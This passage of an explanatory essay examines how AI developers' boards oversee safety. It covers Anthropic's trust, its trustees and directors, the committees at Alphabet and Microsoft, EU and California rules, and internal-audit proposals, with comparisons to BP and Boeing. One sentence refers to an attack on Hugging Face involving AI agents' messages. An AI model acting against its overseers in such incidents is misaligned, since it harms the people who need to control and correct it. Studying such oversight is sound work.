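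*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal report, says the trust can stop company decisions. The policy supports that claim only in this one situation. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the company denied in its share offering documents that the trust has any authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement that the company defer to its board over a release.

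The trust's right to demand an outside review, which it gained in April 2026, may prove more useful than the veto. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see a nearly unredacted version of the report. Their review would give the trustees an account of the risks from someone other than the managers who made the decision. BP's directors lacked such an account before Texas City. But the review is likely to arrive late, because reviewers get the report within a week of the board receiving it and then have 30 days to comment. The model may already be on sale by then.

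Staff can also anonymously report that the company is breaking its own policy, and the board receives an update on these reports every quarter. If a report is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director must be able to receive it.

### What the trustees and directors know about AI

In its share offering documents, Anthropic describes trustees with expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". The four who were serving in October 2026 cover the last three fields better than the first:

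- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities.
- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.
- Ben Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard astrophysicist who advises the US government on defence and technology.

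A fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". It was closer to an AI safety body in 2023, when its five original trustees included Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee. Shah is the only original trustee who remains.

Anthropic justifies the choice of newer trustees by arguing that AI will affect much more than computer science. When the trust appointed Bernanke in July, Anthropic (2026) emphasised his experience of how economies react to sudden disruption. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Daniela Amodei praised Stubbs for following the evidence when it contradicted the prevailing view in his field. Those are good qualities in trustees, whose main job is to choose directors, and a group of generalists could do that job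 well by choosing directors who understand AI safety.

So far the trust has chosen other kinds of people. Its three directors in October were Narasimhan, Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, and Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors who also worked in the White House. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is an AI researcher and gives the board technical knowledge, but he is also one of the two people whose release decisions the board is supposed to oversee. An independent director who doubted his account of a model's risks would have no other director with a similar background to ask.

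The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust appointed both, so the founders did not choose their own overseers. Narasimhan has relevant experience because he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. A drug company has to show regulators that a product is safe before selling it, which is close to what an AI developer ought to do before a release. However, he has seen that process from the seller's side, and he also has another very large company to run. A two-member committee has little spare capacity, and the one at Pike River, which was the same size, stopped meeting.

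The trustees' independence depends on more than owning no shares. Frazier called the selection of five people for this role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and they and their successors have chosen the rest. In August 2026 one trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. He may have been independent until then, but if trustees can expect senior jobs at the company, they have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers. A waiting period between the two roles would be an easy remedy.

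Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test will come when the public benefit "becomes costly". Kolter has testified about releases that OpenAI's committee delayed, but no comparable account exists for Anthropic's trust. The public knows which directors the trust has appointed, but not what those directors did when safety and revenue conflicted.

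### Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta

The larger technology companies have mostly assigned AI oversight to existing board committees. Microsoft gave oversight of responsible AI to its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. Meta's directors oversee risk mainly through an audit and risk oversight committee, and Alphabet, Google's parent, relies on its audit and compliance committee.

In 2024 a shareholder proposed that Alphabet write oversight of AI into that committee's charter. The board opposed the proposal and it failed. The company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held just over half the votes, so it could not have passed without them. Anthropic's founders now have similar power over shareholder proposals, but Anthropic, unlike Alphabet, has a trust that chooses most of its directors.

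Audit committees did not give PG&E or Boeing effective safety oversight before their disasters. These committees have a lot of other work, and their members usually qualify through their knowledge of accounting. Microsoft's committee has a related problem, since it covers subjects as far apart as carbon emissions and public policy. BP's SEEAC had a similarly broad remit and hardly looked at drilling.

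Some directors of these companies know computing well. John Hennessy, who chaired Alphabet's board in 2025, is a distinguished computer scientist, and Page and Brin built Google's search engine. Reid Hoffman, then a director of Microsoft, had co-founded an AI company and served on OpenAI's board. None of them has specialised in AI safety as Kolter and Christiano have. This gap matters less than the one at BP, where no director had worked in refining, because a good computer scientist can probably follow an argument about whether a model test was valid.

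The bodies that examine models sit below board level. Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, sends plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities to internal groups of staff and executives, such as its AGI Safety Council. These groups may be very good at the work, but they are comparable to BP's and Boeing's safety departments rather than to those companies' board committees.

### What the rules ask of boards

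The European Union comes closest to asking for a board safety committee. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most advanced models, the code separates four responsibilities:

- overseeing how the company manages severe risks;
- managing those risks day to day;
- supporting and monitoring the people who manage them;
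- checking that the whole arrangement works, and reporting on it to those who oversee it.

The code suggests giving the first of these responsibilities to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. Alphabet's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's committees would all fit that description. The fourth responsibility could make more difference because it gives directors a source of information other than the managers in charge of the risks.

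A developer can decline to sign the code and show compliance in some other way. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these provisions.

California took a lighter approach in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The framework must describe the developer's internal governance, but the law doesn't specify how that governance should work, so a developer could meet this requirement by giving every decision to an executive.

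One provision of the law does involve the board, requiring large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers and to share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report doesn't receive it. This requirement would have helped at Boeing, whose directors did not hear employees' safety complaints before the crashes. But quarterly reports were not enough at Massey, so directors need more than a legal right to the information.

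The White House accord of September 2026 sets deadlines for internal safety teams, outside auditors and minimum internal controls. Management runs the safety teams and internal controls, but an outside auditor could report to either the chief executive or the board. An auditor who reports to the chief executive gives managers a second opinion, which they can keep to themselves. If the auditor reported to the board instead, they would do for an AI developer what Duane Wilson did for BP, and could cover more than a fixed list of old recommendations.

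None of these three sets of rules calls for a named director with expertise in the hazard, like the one the CSB wanted BP to appoint. California requires safety experience on the boards of its electric utilities but not on those of its AI developers.

### Proposals for AI developers' boards

Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, has made the most detailed case for copying other industries. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), he proposed a team inside each company that checks whether its risk management works and reports directly to the board. The team's members would work for the company but be independent of senior management. Banks and most large listed companies already have internal auditors.

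Schuett's model has three lines. The first is the researchers and product managers who build an AI model and are responsible for its risks. The second is the risk and compliance specialists who help and challenge them. The third is the internal auditors, who examine the work of both. The auditors might check whether the safety team ran the tests it promised, whether anyone changed a threshold after seeing the results, and whether warnings from staff reached the people who could act on them. They could also receive complaints from whistleblowers.

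This would help with a weakness of every board in this history: part-time directors have no staff of their own. After the attack on Hugging Face, an internal auditor could have told OpenAI's committee which employees had noticed the agents' messages and whom they had informed.

Schuett acknowledges that auditors slow a company down, that senior managers can capture them, and that they are only as good as their ability to recognise bad practice. The last problem is especially hard in AI. An auditor can compare a refinery's inspections with an established engineering standard, but AI developers are still working out which tests reveal a dangerous model. An auditor may therefore confirm that an AI company followed its own procedure even though the procedure was inadequate.

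Better information also helps only if directors act on it, and BP's board committee failed to act on the warnings it had before the Texas City refinery explosion.

Any proposal to put AI experts on boards also faces a shortage of candidates. Most people who understand advanced models well enough to challenge a developer have worked for one, advised one or received research money from one. A strict ban on such ties would have kept both Christiano and Kolter off OpenAI's board, leaving mostly people like Bernanke and Narasimhan.

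That is a reason to mix the two kinds of director instead of choosing between them. The CSB did not object to refinery experts who had worked for other oil companies, and experts without that experience would have been hard to find. Recent pay, shares and hopes of a future job create more serious conflicts of interest than past work in the industry, and a company can set rules for all three. Another option is a non-voting adviser, like the one BP's committee eventually had.

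The other common objection is that boards act too slowly. Boards usually meet a few times a year, while AI developers release models every few weeks and may have to react to a competitor or a security failure within days. A committee that met only as often as BP's did could not approve every release.

A safety committee can meet outside the board's regular schedule. Boeing's met at short notice after the door plug blowout, and OpenAI's already reviews major releases. Directors could also approve release conditions in advance, such as which tests a model must pass and who outside the company must see the results, and then meet only when managers want an exception. Anthropic's rule on marginal risk already works this way, but it would be stronger if someone other than the company's own officer decided when it applied.
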